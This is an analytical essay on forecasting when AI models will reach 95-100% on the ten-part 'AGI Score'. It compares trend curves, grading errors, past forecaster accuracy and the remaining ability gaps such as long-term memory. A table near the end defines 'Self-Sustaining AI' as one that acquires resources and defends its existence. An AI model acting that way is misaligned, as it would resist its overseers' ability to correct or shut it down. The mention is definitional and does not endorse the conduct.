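The score rose 30 points in the 28.8 months between the two models' releases, or about 1.04 points a month. GPT-5 was 38 points short of the 95% in Khoja's forecast. At the same pace, later models would gain those points in 36.5 months, reaching 95% in August 2028 and 100% in January 2029.

A straight line then carries on past 100%, which no score can do. It fails in the other direction too, because it gives a negative score for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Quantities with a ceiling often follow an S-shaped curve instead, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. The best-known one is the logistic curve. If $s$ is the score as a fraction of 1 and $t$ is time, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

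$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a + bt$

The left-hand side is ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73), or −0.99, for GPT-4 and 0.28 for GPT-5, a rise of 0.044 a month. At that rate, it takes another 60 months, until August 2030, to reach 2.94, which corresponds to a score of 95%. The curve reaches 99% in September 2033 and never reaches 100%.

Other curves fit too. An exponential curve grows by a constant percentage each month. A Gompertz curve is S-shaped like the logistic but starts to slow down earlier, at about 37% of its ceiling instead of 50%.

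| Curve | Score in December 2026 | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 86% | March 2027 |
| Straight line | 74% | August 2028 |
| Logistic | 73% | August 2030 |
| Gompertz | 70% | May 2032 |

All four curves pass exactly through both published scores, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one to another. Each curve has two adjustable numbers (if the S-curves' ceiling is fixed at 100%), which is nearly always enough to match two points.

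A third score would be of limited help in choosing between the curves. In May 2024, halfway between the two releases, all four curves give scores between 39% and 42%, so grading a model from that month would probably not show which one is right. Grading one of today's best models could count against the exponential curve, but the straight line and the logistic curve are only about one percentage point apart in December 2026. They don't differ by five percentage points until February 2028, six months before the line reaches 95%. Until then, a forecaster would have trouble telling whether the score would reach 95% in 2028 or in 2030.

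The date also depends on where the logistic curve levels off. If it levels off at 96% instead of 100%, perhaps because a few tasks are faulty, it reaches 95% in March 2033, but if it levels off at 94%, it never reaches 95%.

Choosing a curve to project the score means guessing how hard the remaining skills are. If models pass the thresholds for these skills at regular intervals, the score rises in a straight line. If they pass a few early, most in the middle and a few very late, the score follows an S-curve. If several of the remaining skills depend on one discovery, the score stays flat and then jumps.

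### Projecting the ten components separately

The ten components didn't rise at the same rate. Extending each one in its own straight line, and stopping at 10 points, gives these dates:

| Component | GPT-5's points | Gain since GPT-4 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 | +4 | Already reached |
| Mathematics | 10 | +6 | Already reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | +7 | August 2026 |
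| Auditory processing | 6 | +6 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 9 | +1 | End of 2027 |
| Visual processing | 4 | +4 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 4 | +2 | October 2032 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 0 | Never |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |

On this projection, the total stops rising at 77% in October 2032. In August 2028, when the straight line for the total reaches 95%, the ten components add up to only about 73%.

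The two methods give different results from the start. Reading, writing and mathematics supplied 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, and all three have now reached their maximum scores. Without them, the pace falls from 1.04 points a month to 0.69, and it falls again each time another component reaches its maximum.

But a forecast of "never" is no better founded than one of August 2028. It extends a flat line through two scores of zero for memory storage, which assumes that no developer will build a model that keeps learning after training. Such a model might gain several points there at once.

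Projecting the total along a straight line means assuming the opposite. To reach 95%, later models must gain 38 points, but GPT-5 is missing only 20 outside the three memory and speed components. At least 18 points must therefore come from those three components, where the two scores show no progress.

Some of the past gains also can't be repeated. 12 of the 30 points came from kinds of input and output that GPT-4 lacked, so a forecaster might use only the other 18 to estimate the pace. A straight line at that slower pace reaches 95% around the end of August 2030, close to the logistic curve's date.

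### What errors in the grading do to the date

Suppose each total could be wrong by five points either way. The effect depends on whether the two errors go in the same direction:

| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 95% | Logistic curve reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 57% | August 2028 | August 2030 |
| 32% | 62% | March 2028 | May 2030 |
| 22% | 52% | January 2029 | September 2030 |
| 22% | 62% | About August 2027 | December 2028 |
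| 32% | 52% | October 2030 | November 2033 |

A grader who is equally strict or lenient with both models moves the straight-line date by only five months. Errors in opposite directions move it much further because they change the slope as well as the remaining distance. They can make the date about a year earlier or more than two years later. These are worst cases, and most pairs of errors would move the date less.

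Small corrections matter too. When GPT-5's total fell from 58% to 57%, the straight-line date for 95% moved from June to August 2028.

A forecaster could reduce this error by having the same people grade every model under the same rules. But the forecaster would still have to choose a curve, and that choice moves the date by two years even if both totals are exactly right.

### The curves that other benchmarks have followed

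If AI benchmarks always followed the same kind of curve, a forecaster could reasonably assume that the AGI Score would too. Krakauer tested whether they do, using five benchmarks. For each one, he fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the best score any model had achieved by each date.

He compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as a fit gets closer to the data and rises with each extra adjustable number. A lower AIC is better, and by a common rule of thumb a difference of less than 2 gives little reason to prefer one fit over another.

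| Benchmark | Data points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic |

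Only MATH has a clear winner, the straight line. On GPQA Diamond the line fits very badly, but the two S-curves are only 0.1 apart. On MMLU and GSM8K all three fits are within 2 of one another, and on HumanEval the Gompertz curve beats the logistic by only 1.1. Each kind of curve comes first on at least one benchmark.

Even these verdicts are shaky, because Krakauer's S-curves each have four adjustable numbers, a lot for seven to ten data points. Statisticians often correct AIC for small samples. On MMLU, that correction adds at least 20 to each S-curve's AIC and at most 8 to the line's, so the line would have the better AIC instead. Krakauer warns that the small samples make his statistical conclusions provisional.

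A curve can fit past scores well and still be a poor guide to where they will level off. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, but the maximum possible score is 100%. The logistic curves for MMLU and GPQA Diamond level off at 94% and 92%. If the AGI Score levelled off at either of those values, no model would ever meet the condition in Khoja's forecast.

### What a predictor has to show

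The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the claim that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the claim that all emeralds are "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two claims differ only about emeralds not examined before that date. Similarly, a straight line and a logistic curve can both pass through GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores but give different forecasts for later models.

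Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses Goodman's puzzle to work out when we can extend AI test results to new cases. He calls such an extension a projection, and its projectibility is how well the evidence supports it. Projectibility belongs to a particular inference, so it makes no sense to call a benchmark projectible without naming the new cases. The same results may be strong evidence about performance on further questions of the same type but weak evidence about professional work or next year's models.

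Reynolds distinguishes four roles for a score, each of which needs its own evidence. Applied to the AGI Score, they look like this:

| Role | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 points | Sound sampling, grading and arithmetic |
| Measure | The points reflect abilities such as memory | Evidence about the tasks, how systems solve them, and how the scores relate to one another and to other results |
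| Predictor | A model will score 95% by August 2028 | Accurate predictions of results that the forecaster didn't use to make them |
| Guide to decisions | A government should prepare for AGI by 2028 | A link to real consequences, to the available policies and to the people they affect |

Perfect grading would make GPT-5's 57% a good description of the model, but not necessarily a good predictor. But Reynolds also points out that a score can predict a limited outcome even if it doesn't measure any single ability. Doubts about whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines therefore don't rule out a projection. A flawed score might still rise in a regular pattern, which a forecaster could use after confirming it.

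To check such a forecast, Reynolds asks for a chronological holdout at the stated horizon. The forecaster sets aside the latest results, predicts them from the earlier ones, and compares the prediction with the actual results. The gap between the earlier and later results must be as long as the forecast's horizon, so a forecast three years ahead needs a test across three years. Forecasts based on the AGI Score can't be tested this way yet. If we set GPT-5 aside, only GPT-4 remains, and one point isn't enough to calculate a slope.

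The 47 separate marks also do not provide 47 observations, because each model counts only once towards a claim about how scores rise from model to model. Reynolds describes a similar mistake in research on legal software, where someone uses one system's benchmark results to explain its errors on hundreds of separate requests. The results are the same for every request, so the method "manufactures a sample size by repeating a constant".

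Reynolds's paper includes an invented example of how to report such claims. A law firm tests an AI assistant that drafts research memos, and a lawyer reviews each one. Of 200 memos on one type of question, one still has a serious defect after review. The firm can be 95% confident that the true rate of such defects is below 2.35%, which is within its limit of 3%, so Reynolds marks the claim "supported". He marks the claim that a later version of the software would do as well "unresolved", because nobody tested a later version. By the same standard, the claim that a model will score 95% in August 2028 is unresolved.

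Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a proper test of score forecasts on 19 open-source models and 12 sets of dated questions, some of which cover more than a decade. They predicted each model's score for each year or month using only results from earlier periods, then compared the prediction with the actual score. For yearly scores, using the latest score as the prediction gave an average error about a third smaller than using the average of all past scores. Predictions got worse as the results they were based on got older.

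They followed fixed models as the questions changed, rather than progress from one model to the next, so their error rates don't apply to the AGI Score. But their method would work for the AGI Score. Graders would have to score perhaps a dozen models from different years under the same rules, and a forecaster would have to predict those scores more accurately than the simplest guess, that the next model will score the same as the last.

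### How well people have forecast benchmark scores

There is still a good case for projecting. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time accounts for between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in models' benchmark scores. A forecaster who ignores the trend has to rely on judgement alone, and people's judgement of AI progress has often been poor.

The best recent evidence comes from a survey that asked 421 people, around the end of 2024, to predict benchmark results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

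| Benchmark | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

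This is a good record for a year in which all five scores rose a great deal. Some forecasters also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about 81% of those ranges contained it across the five benchmarks.

Past trends were a useful guide in some cases and misleading in others. Epoch AI attributes the 20-point miss on Cybench partly to forecasters who relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters reasoned that scores climb quickly on the steep part of a benchmark's S-curve, and they guessed too high. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10% too high after o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%.

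The survey didn't include a mechanical extrapolation, so it can't show whether a rough trend would have beaten the forecasters, but it does give an idea of the likely errors. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points after about a year. At the straight line's pace, a 10-point error on the AGI Score would move the date by about ten months, and the projection to 95% covers three years rather than one.

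People who forecast benchmark scores equally well can also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 with those who expected this later. The second group predicted the scores slightly more accurately, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Accuracy about next year's scores therefore gave little support to either group's date.

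Forecasts were less accurate in a longer test. In 2022, 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" with proven records, answered questions about AI and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher than the participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. Some of these forecasts were made almost three years ahead, about the time between GPT-5's release and August 2028.

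Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year, but it reached only 74.5%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how one combines the predictions, and a simple average gives 75%.

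Forecasting errors can change direction within a year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her benchmark forecasts for that year had been somewhat too high. The newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 soon felt "much too conservative".

By August, AI systems were reaching her other milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, with several systems getting full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics, such as organising a child's birthday party, were roughly on schedule. She says she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. The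 AGI Score may have the same bias because it also consists of well-specified tasks.

The rate of progress can also change. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new data and revised estimates moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Extending a line through OpenAI's earlier ARC-AGI-3 scores would not have predicted their jump between July and September 2026.

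A projection can still show what a proposed date implies. To reach 95% by the end of 2027, models would have to gain 38 points in the time it took to gain the last 30. That is only about a quarter faster, so the total alone gives little reason to rule out that date, but at least 18 of those points would have to come from memory and speed. If no model reached 95% until August 2040, the average gain would be about 0.2 points a month, a fifth of the past pace. Anyone who expects that has to explain why progress would slow so much, and the most obvious explanation to examine is the difficulty of long-term memory.

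## Can a date be reached by judging the missing abilities one by one?

Judging each missing ability separately can produce a date, but the date will rest mostly on those judgements, because the scores show only where points are missing. In the most careful attempt, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott went through the areas where GPT-5 loses points and estimated what kind of advance each would take. This method can use evidence that a curve fitted to the total scores leaves out, such as the fact that a rival company's model already makes fewer mistakes.

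They distinguish three sizes of advance. "Business-as-usual" progress is incremental research and engineering. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which appeared in 2024. A paradigm shift, such as the Transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models), reshapes the whole field. They judge that six of the seven gaps need only business-as-usual progress, one needs a standard breakthrough and none needs a paradigm shift.

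| Gap | Points GPT-5 is missing | Main evidence | Advance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 6 | Fast progress on SPACE, near-chance results on IntPhys 2 | Ordinary engineering |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Models solve puzzles better as text than as pictures | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 4 | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest companies | Ordinary engineering |
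| Speed | 7 | Models get faster and cheaper every year | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 6 | Fast progress on MindCube | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Claude models hallucinate less than GPT-5 | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Leading companies are working on it | Standard breakthrough |

The seven gaps account for 42 of GPT-5's 43 missing points, and the remaining point is in general knowledge. On this view, ordinary engineering will supply 32 of those 42 points, and a single breakthrough will supply the other ten.

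The evidence is much better for some gaps than for others. Khoja and Hiscott give no test scores for hearing or speed, which together account for 11 missing points. For hearing, they point to Sesame AI, a start-up whose voice models outperformed those of much larger companies. Their inference that the large companies have neglected sound rather than run into a hard problem seems reasonable.

The ratings for speed and retrieval are harder to reconcile with the scores, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on either. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to supply all 13 points missing in these two areas. That is reasonable for hallucinations, because Claude's lower rate shows that known methods can help. But hallucinations account for only four of the six points missing for retrieval. The other two are for fluency (producing ideas, names or sketches quickly), which the article doesn't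 discuss.

### Spatial reasoning and working memory

On part of SPACE, Apple's benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. The two models came out 15 months apart, so at that pace a model would have matched people by about June 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a SPACE score for a newer model, so we can't tell whether that happened. Similar tests suggest that a large gap remained for at least part of 2026:

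- *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports 50.0% for GPT-5.2 on a mental imagery task, compared with about 79% for people. The best earlier model had scored 36%.
- In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% on a broader spatial test and people scored 87.8%. The best AI result trailed people by 51 points on questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint.
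- *From Perception to Simulation* (2026) tests whether models can track a scene through several imagined changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58.9% and was 16% behind people.

The first result shows clear progress, but in all three these models were still well short of people. These results can't measure how much of the SPACE gap has closed, because the questions differ in difficulty.

MindCube, which Khoja and Hiscott use as evidence about working memory, has more recent results. A model gets a few views of a place and must work out its layout, often by imagining a move or a turn. This task corresponds to spatial navigation, one of the four tasks in the AGI Score's visual working memory tests.

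| System | MindCube score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.9% or 75.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.6% |
| People | 94.5% |

The first two scores come from Khoja and Hiscott, and the last three model scores from *SpatialMind* (2026). The human score and the lower figure for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Spatial-TTT* (2026), which used a smaller version of the test. The higher figure comes from *World2Mind* (2026), where adding mapping tools raised it to 81.6%.

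Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026, scored about 12 points higher than GPT-5. That would be roughly the same monthly gain as from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But the two scores for Gemini 3 Pro differ by 11 points, so nearly all of the apparent gain could be due to differences in how researchers ran the test. None of these systems is among the strongest of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a MindCube score for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

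Small specialised models have already caught up with people on this test. *SpatialMind* reports 94.6% for a model with about five billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. In *From Views to Worlds* (2026), researchers raised a small model's score from 34.5% to 90.8% by training it on MindCube questions and letting it look around a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Training alone raised the score to 74.8%, and the reconstruction alone raised it to 43.8%.

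These results partly support Khoja and Hiscott, since ordinary engineering was clearly enough to raise the score. But the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. *SpatialMind* also includes two versions of another small model, SpatialStack. The original scored 41.5% on MindCube, and a version retrained on data that included MindCube questions scored 94.5%. The retrained version's average on five other spatial benchmarks was less than three points higher than the original's, and it did worse on one of them. A developer could close the MindCube gap this way without fixing most of the underlying weakness.

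### Videos of impossible events

IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether a model understands how objects behave. It consists of short videos, half of which show physically impossible events. In one pair, a solid object stops at an obstacle in the first video and passes through it in the second. Random guessing scores 50%, and people get nearly everything right.

When Khoja and Hiscott wrote their article, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They noted that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought fundamental advances might be needed. They disagreed, and wrote that large gains from ordinary engineering "would not surprise" them, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

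Tests of open models in 2026 found little sign of such gains. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, which all scored between 48% and 50% when asked directly. Giving the models written rules and examples from similar physical events raised the best score to 54%.

A score of 50% can also come from giving the same answer nearly every time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, found that one model judged 93% of the possible videos correctly but only 7% of the impossible ones, because it called almost everything possible. After they trained it on matched pairs of videos, the figures were 45% and 57%. The training removed most of the model's bias but raised its overall accuracy by only about one point, to 51%.

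Reka, an AI company, reports that even state-of-the-art vision models miss basic violations such as vanishing objects. It recommends testing whether a model can identify which object broke the rules and when, since a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck.

Models may have some of the relevant information without using it. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a video is possible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for probes of several video models. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a probe of Meta's V-JEPA 2 was about 58% accurate. V-JEPA 2 follows an approach that LeCun has long advocated, and that approach hasn't solved the problem yet either.

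None of these IntPhys 2 results comes from a leading commercial model. They show that the expected gains haven't appeared in the smaller models, but Khoja and Hiscott could still be right about frontier systems.

The AGI Score also gives this ability very little weight. Spotting an impossible event is one of five perception tasks and is worth two points out of 100. Even if LeCun is right that the problem will take another decade, a model could score 98% without solving it.

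### Visual puzzles and hallucinations

Progress on visual puzzles has been much faster. Khoja and Hiscott give two reasons to attribute GPT-5's trouble with picture puzzles to perception. On a version of Raven's matrices, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text instead of images. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he enlarged them without changing their logic, a change that would hardly bother a person.

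Within two months, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2, about three times GPT-5.1's score, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Several models have since passed 90%. Of all the tests in this area, ARC-AGI-2 most clearly supports the expectation of fast progress. It is weaker evidence about vision, because a model can solve an ARC puzzle written as rows of numbers without processing an image.

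The article relies on SimpleQA to assess hallucinations. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions, and the AGI Score requires a rate below 5%. A developer can lower the rate by teaching a model more facts or by training it to admit when it doesn't know. The second method makes it quite plausible that ordinary engineering could bring the rate below 5%.

When Claude Opus 4.7 didn't give the right answer on a different test, it gave a wrong one 36% of the time. A model that did the same on SimpleQA would have to answer about 86% of the questions correctly to bring its hallucination rate below 5%, since 36% of the remaining 14% is about 5%. A model with GPT-5.5's wrong-answer rate of 86% would need to answer about 94% correctly.

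### The one gap that needs a breakthrough

Khoja and Hiscott call long-term memory storage the most uncertain of the gaps. They argue that it needs only a standard breakthrough, relying largely on what company leaders said in 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named memory as a key missing ability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that users want it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that many ideas close to existing ones could perhaps provide continual learning.

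These statements are good evidence that companies are trying to solve the problem, but weaker evidence that a solution is close, since AI company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic. Saved notes have improved since then, but learning through changes to a model's weights is still much less mature.

The size of a breakthrough also doesn't determine when it will happen. Two forecasters could agree that continual learning needs one idea as important as the reasoning models, and disagree by ten years about when someone will find it.

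### Seven likely events can be unlikely together

Suppose each of the seven gaps has a 90% chance of closing by a certain date. The chance that all seven close depends on how the gaps are related:

| Relationship between the gaps | Chance that all seven close |
|---|---|
| No two ever stay open together | 30% |
| Independent | 48% |
| Partly dependent on the general pace of progress | 70% |
| All close or none do | 90% |

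If the gaps are independent, the chance of closing all seven is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. The lowest possible chance is 30%, because with a 10% chance of failure on each gap, the chance of at least one failure is at most 70%. The chance could be that low if companies had to neglect one problem to solve another.

The 70% row assumes an 80% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each gap has a 98% chance of closing, and a 20% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 58% chance. Each gap still has a 90% chance overall, but failures tend to occur together, so all the gaps close in more cases.

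The real gaps are certainly related. Better vision would help with picture puzzles, working memory and several speed tests, while a war or strict regulation could delay all seven. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, a list of forecasts that Khoja published with his colleague Richard Ren (Ren and Khoja, 2025), describes its questions as "quite correlated" in a footnote. Nobody has estimated how closely the seven gaps are related, though, and the strength of that relationship could change the total by tens of percentage points.

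If the gaps are independent and all have to close, Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance by the end of 2028 requires each gap to have about a 91% chance of closing by then. His forecast of 80% by the end of 2030 requires about 97% for each. The required chances are lower if the gaps tend to close together.

His 95% threshold also lets a model pass while missing four points, so it could pass without any progress on either hearing, where GPT-5 is missing four points, or reasoning, where it is missing three. Allowing one of these gaps to remain raises the independent figure from 48% to about 58%, as long as the model gets the last point for general knowledge. But a model that fell one point short in each of the seven areas would score at most 93% and fail.

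### What the memory forecast implies

Ren and Khoja published their list in December 2025, two months after the article. They gave an 80% chance that some AI system would earn at least eight of the ten points for memory storage by the end of 2028. If Khoja still gave a 50% chance of a total above 95% by then, the other abilities would have to reach the scores needed for that total in about 63% of the cases where memory reached eight points, because 0.8 × 0.63 is about 0.5. If that depended on closing six independent gaps, each would need about a 92% chance of closing. A model with eight points for memory could also lose only two points elsewhere and still score above 95%.

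This is optimistic for spatial vision and working memory, given the results so far, although developers still have two years. It is easier to defend for reasoning and hallucinations. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that hallucinations would be roughly fixed by the end of 2028, but they counted reliable citations from the web as a fix. The AGI Score doesn't allow web access on SimpleQA, so their estimate doesn't directly give the chance of earning those four points.

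Their memory forecast gives an 80% chance of a breakthrough over three years, or about 42% a year if the chance is the same every year. If 2026 ended without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the remaining two years would be about 66%. The chance of a total above 95% by the end of 2028 would then fall from 50% to about 41%, if the other gaps looked no easier or harder to close than before.

A forecaster can't yet tell whether to make that adjustment, because nobody seems to have run the storage tests on a 2026 model. Better-than-expected results for other abilities could also offset it. But the example shows an advantage of forecasting each ability separately. With one new result for memory, the forecaster would know which number to change and by how much, which a single date doesn't allow.

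### The same scores with different dates

Hendrycks and colleagues made only one prediction about timing in their paper, that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. They were probably right, although no one has graded the strongest models. The vision models with published results in 2026 mostly performed well below people, and long-term memory was still a serious obstacle. But the prediction was so cautious that people who expect AGI at very different times could agree with it.

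Hendrycks has also said that AGI could easily arrive this decade. This is too vague to score, because someone who thought the chance was 30% and someone who thought it was 80% could both say it.

The paper defines AGI, gives two sets of scores, and warns that 100% was unlikely within a year. It gives no probability for 2028 or 2030, so signing it didn't commit the other authors, including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, to Khoja's dates.

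Andrej Karpathy's estimate of about a decade points to roughly 2035. Khoja and Hiscott wrote their article partly as a reply and concluded that AGI would probably come much sooner, though they acknowledged that their definition might not match what Karpathy had in mind. Even if it did, the ten scores couldn't settle the dispute. Suppose the memory breakthrough is the only real obstacle, and two forecasters both accept GPT-5's score of zero for memory. Counting from the end of 2025, a forecaster who gives the breakthrough a 42% chance each year would put even odds on its arriving by early 2027, while one who gives it 7% a year would put even odds on mid-2035.

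Khoja doesn't seem to have published a new date in 2026 for a score above 95%, but his December 2025 list suggests that he expected very capable systems early. He and Ren gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would work like a remote employee who can complete projects lasting weeks. That is higher than the 50% chance he gave in October for the AGI Score by the end of 2028, but the October forecast requires a public model, while a system used only inside a company would count for the December one.

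Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the interview in which Karpathy gave his estimate, looks for evidence in what companies do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that they pay for large numbers of environments where models practice using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that most of this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

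The argument isn't decisive, because a company might buy such training to improve this year's product while also expecting a breakthrough next year. But spending on these environments is worth tracking alongside test scores. If companies cut back because their models were learning new software by using it, that would be a good reason to forecast an earlier date for memory.

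## Is a score of 100% the event that AGI forecasts are about?

Usually it isn't. A government planning for job losses needs to know when AI will replace workers, and a public health agency needs to know when AI could create a pandemic virus. Either could happen years before or after a model first gets an AGI Score of 100%, so a forecast of that score wouldn't give them the date they need.

### Seven types of AI

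Hendrycks and colleagues draw these distinctions themselves. Near the end of their paper, they define six other types of AI alongside AGI:

| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence |
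| AGI | Match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult |
| Recursive AI | Do all the work of AI research without people and produce much more advanced systems |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people's thinking in virtually every field |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of these systems could arrive before or after AGI. They also say that the AGI Score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and doesn't directly predict automation or how AI will spread through the economy. The score covers abilities that a single well-educated person often has, while an economy depends on the specialist know-how of many people. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI by $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out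 that a product can make billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone did.

A full score is neither necessary nor sufficient for Recursive AI. A system could do AI research by reading papers, writing code, studying charts and keeping notes on its projects, yet score zero for hearing (10 points), for remembering sounds (2), for memory storage if the grader bans its notes (10), and for the seven speed skills that GPT-5 also failed (7). Its total would be 71%, but it might be the most important AI system anyone had built. A model with a full score might be a poor AI researcher, since none of the 47 skills is programming and most well-educated adults can't do AI research either.

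To get from a forecast about the score to a forecast about another event, we need two more probabilities. If $S$ is a model passing the score threshold by some date and $E$ is the other event happening by then,

$P(E) = P(S)\,P(E \mid S) + (1 - P(S))\,P(E \mid \text{not } S)$

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a model will score above 95% by the end of 2028. Suppose someone accepts this and thinks Recursive AI has a 60% chance of arriving by then if a model passes that threshold, and a 30% chance if none does. Their overall forecast for Recursive AI is then 45%. If they give Replacement AI a 10% and a 2% chance in the same two cases, their forecast for it is 6%. These conditional probabilities are invented, but any real forecast of automation that starts from the AGI Score needs similar ones, which have to come from somewhere other than the score.

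Some dangerous abilities may already be arriving before any model reaches a full AGI Score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which ranks above High. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's thresholds aren't the same as the types in the table. A full AGI Score would require a model to store new memories for days without outside help, and nobody seems to have reported a model that can.

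### Great mathematics and unusable charts

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how far apart these events can be. On December 2, Anthropic published a paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is about what stays in place when a space is transformed, as the line through a globe's poles does when the globe spins. In any space with finitely many dimensions, a linear transformation of complex vectors always leaves some line in place like this. The problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of a Hilbert space, the most commonly used kind of infinite-dimensional space, keeps some closed subspace within itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

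The paper proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the proof on November 14. The model constructed a transformation with no nontrivial invariant subspace, as the limit of simpler transformations on larger and larger finite spaces. Mathematicians had been proving special cases since at least 1954, and two attempted full solutions, in 2013 and 2023, gave the opposite answer. Claude's paper is five pages long, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted a formal version.

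This result would add nothing to an AGI Score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. It also wouldn't count towards Khoja's forecast, which requires a publicly released model.

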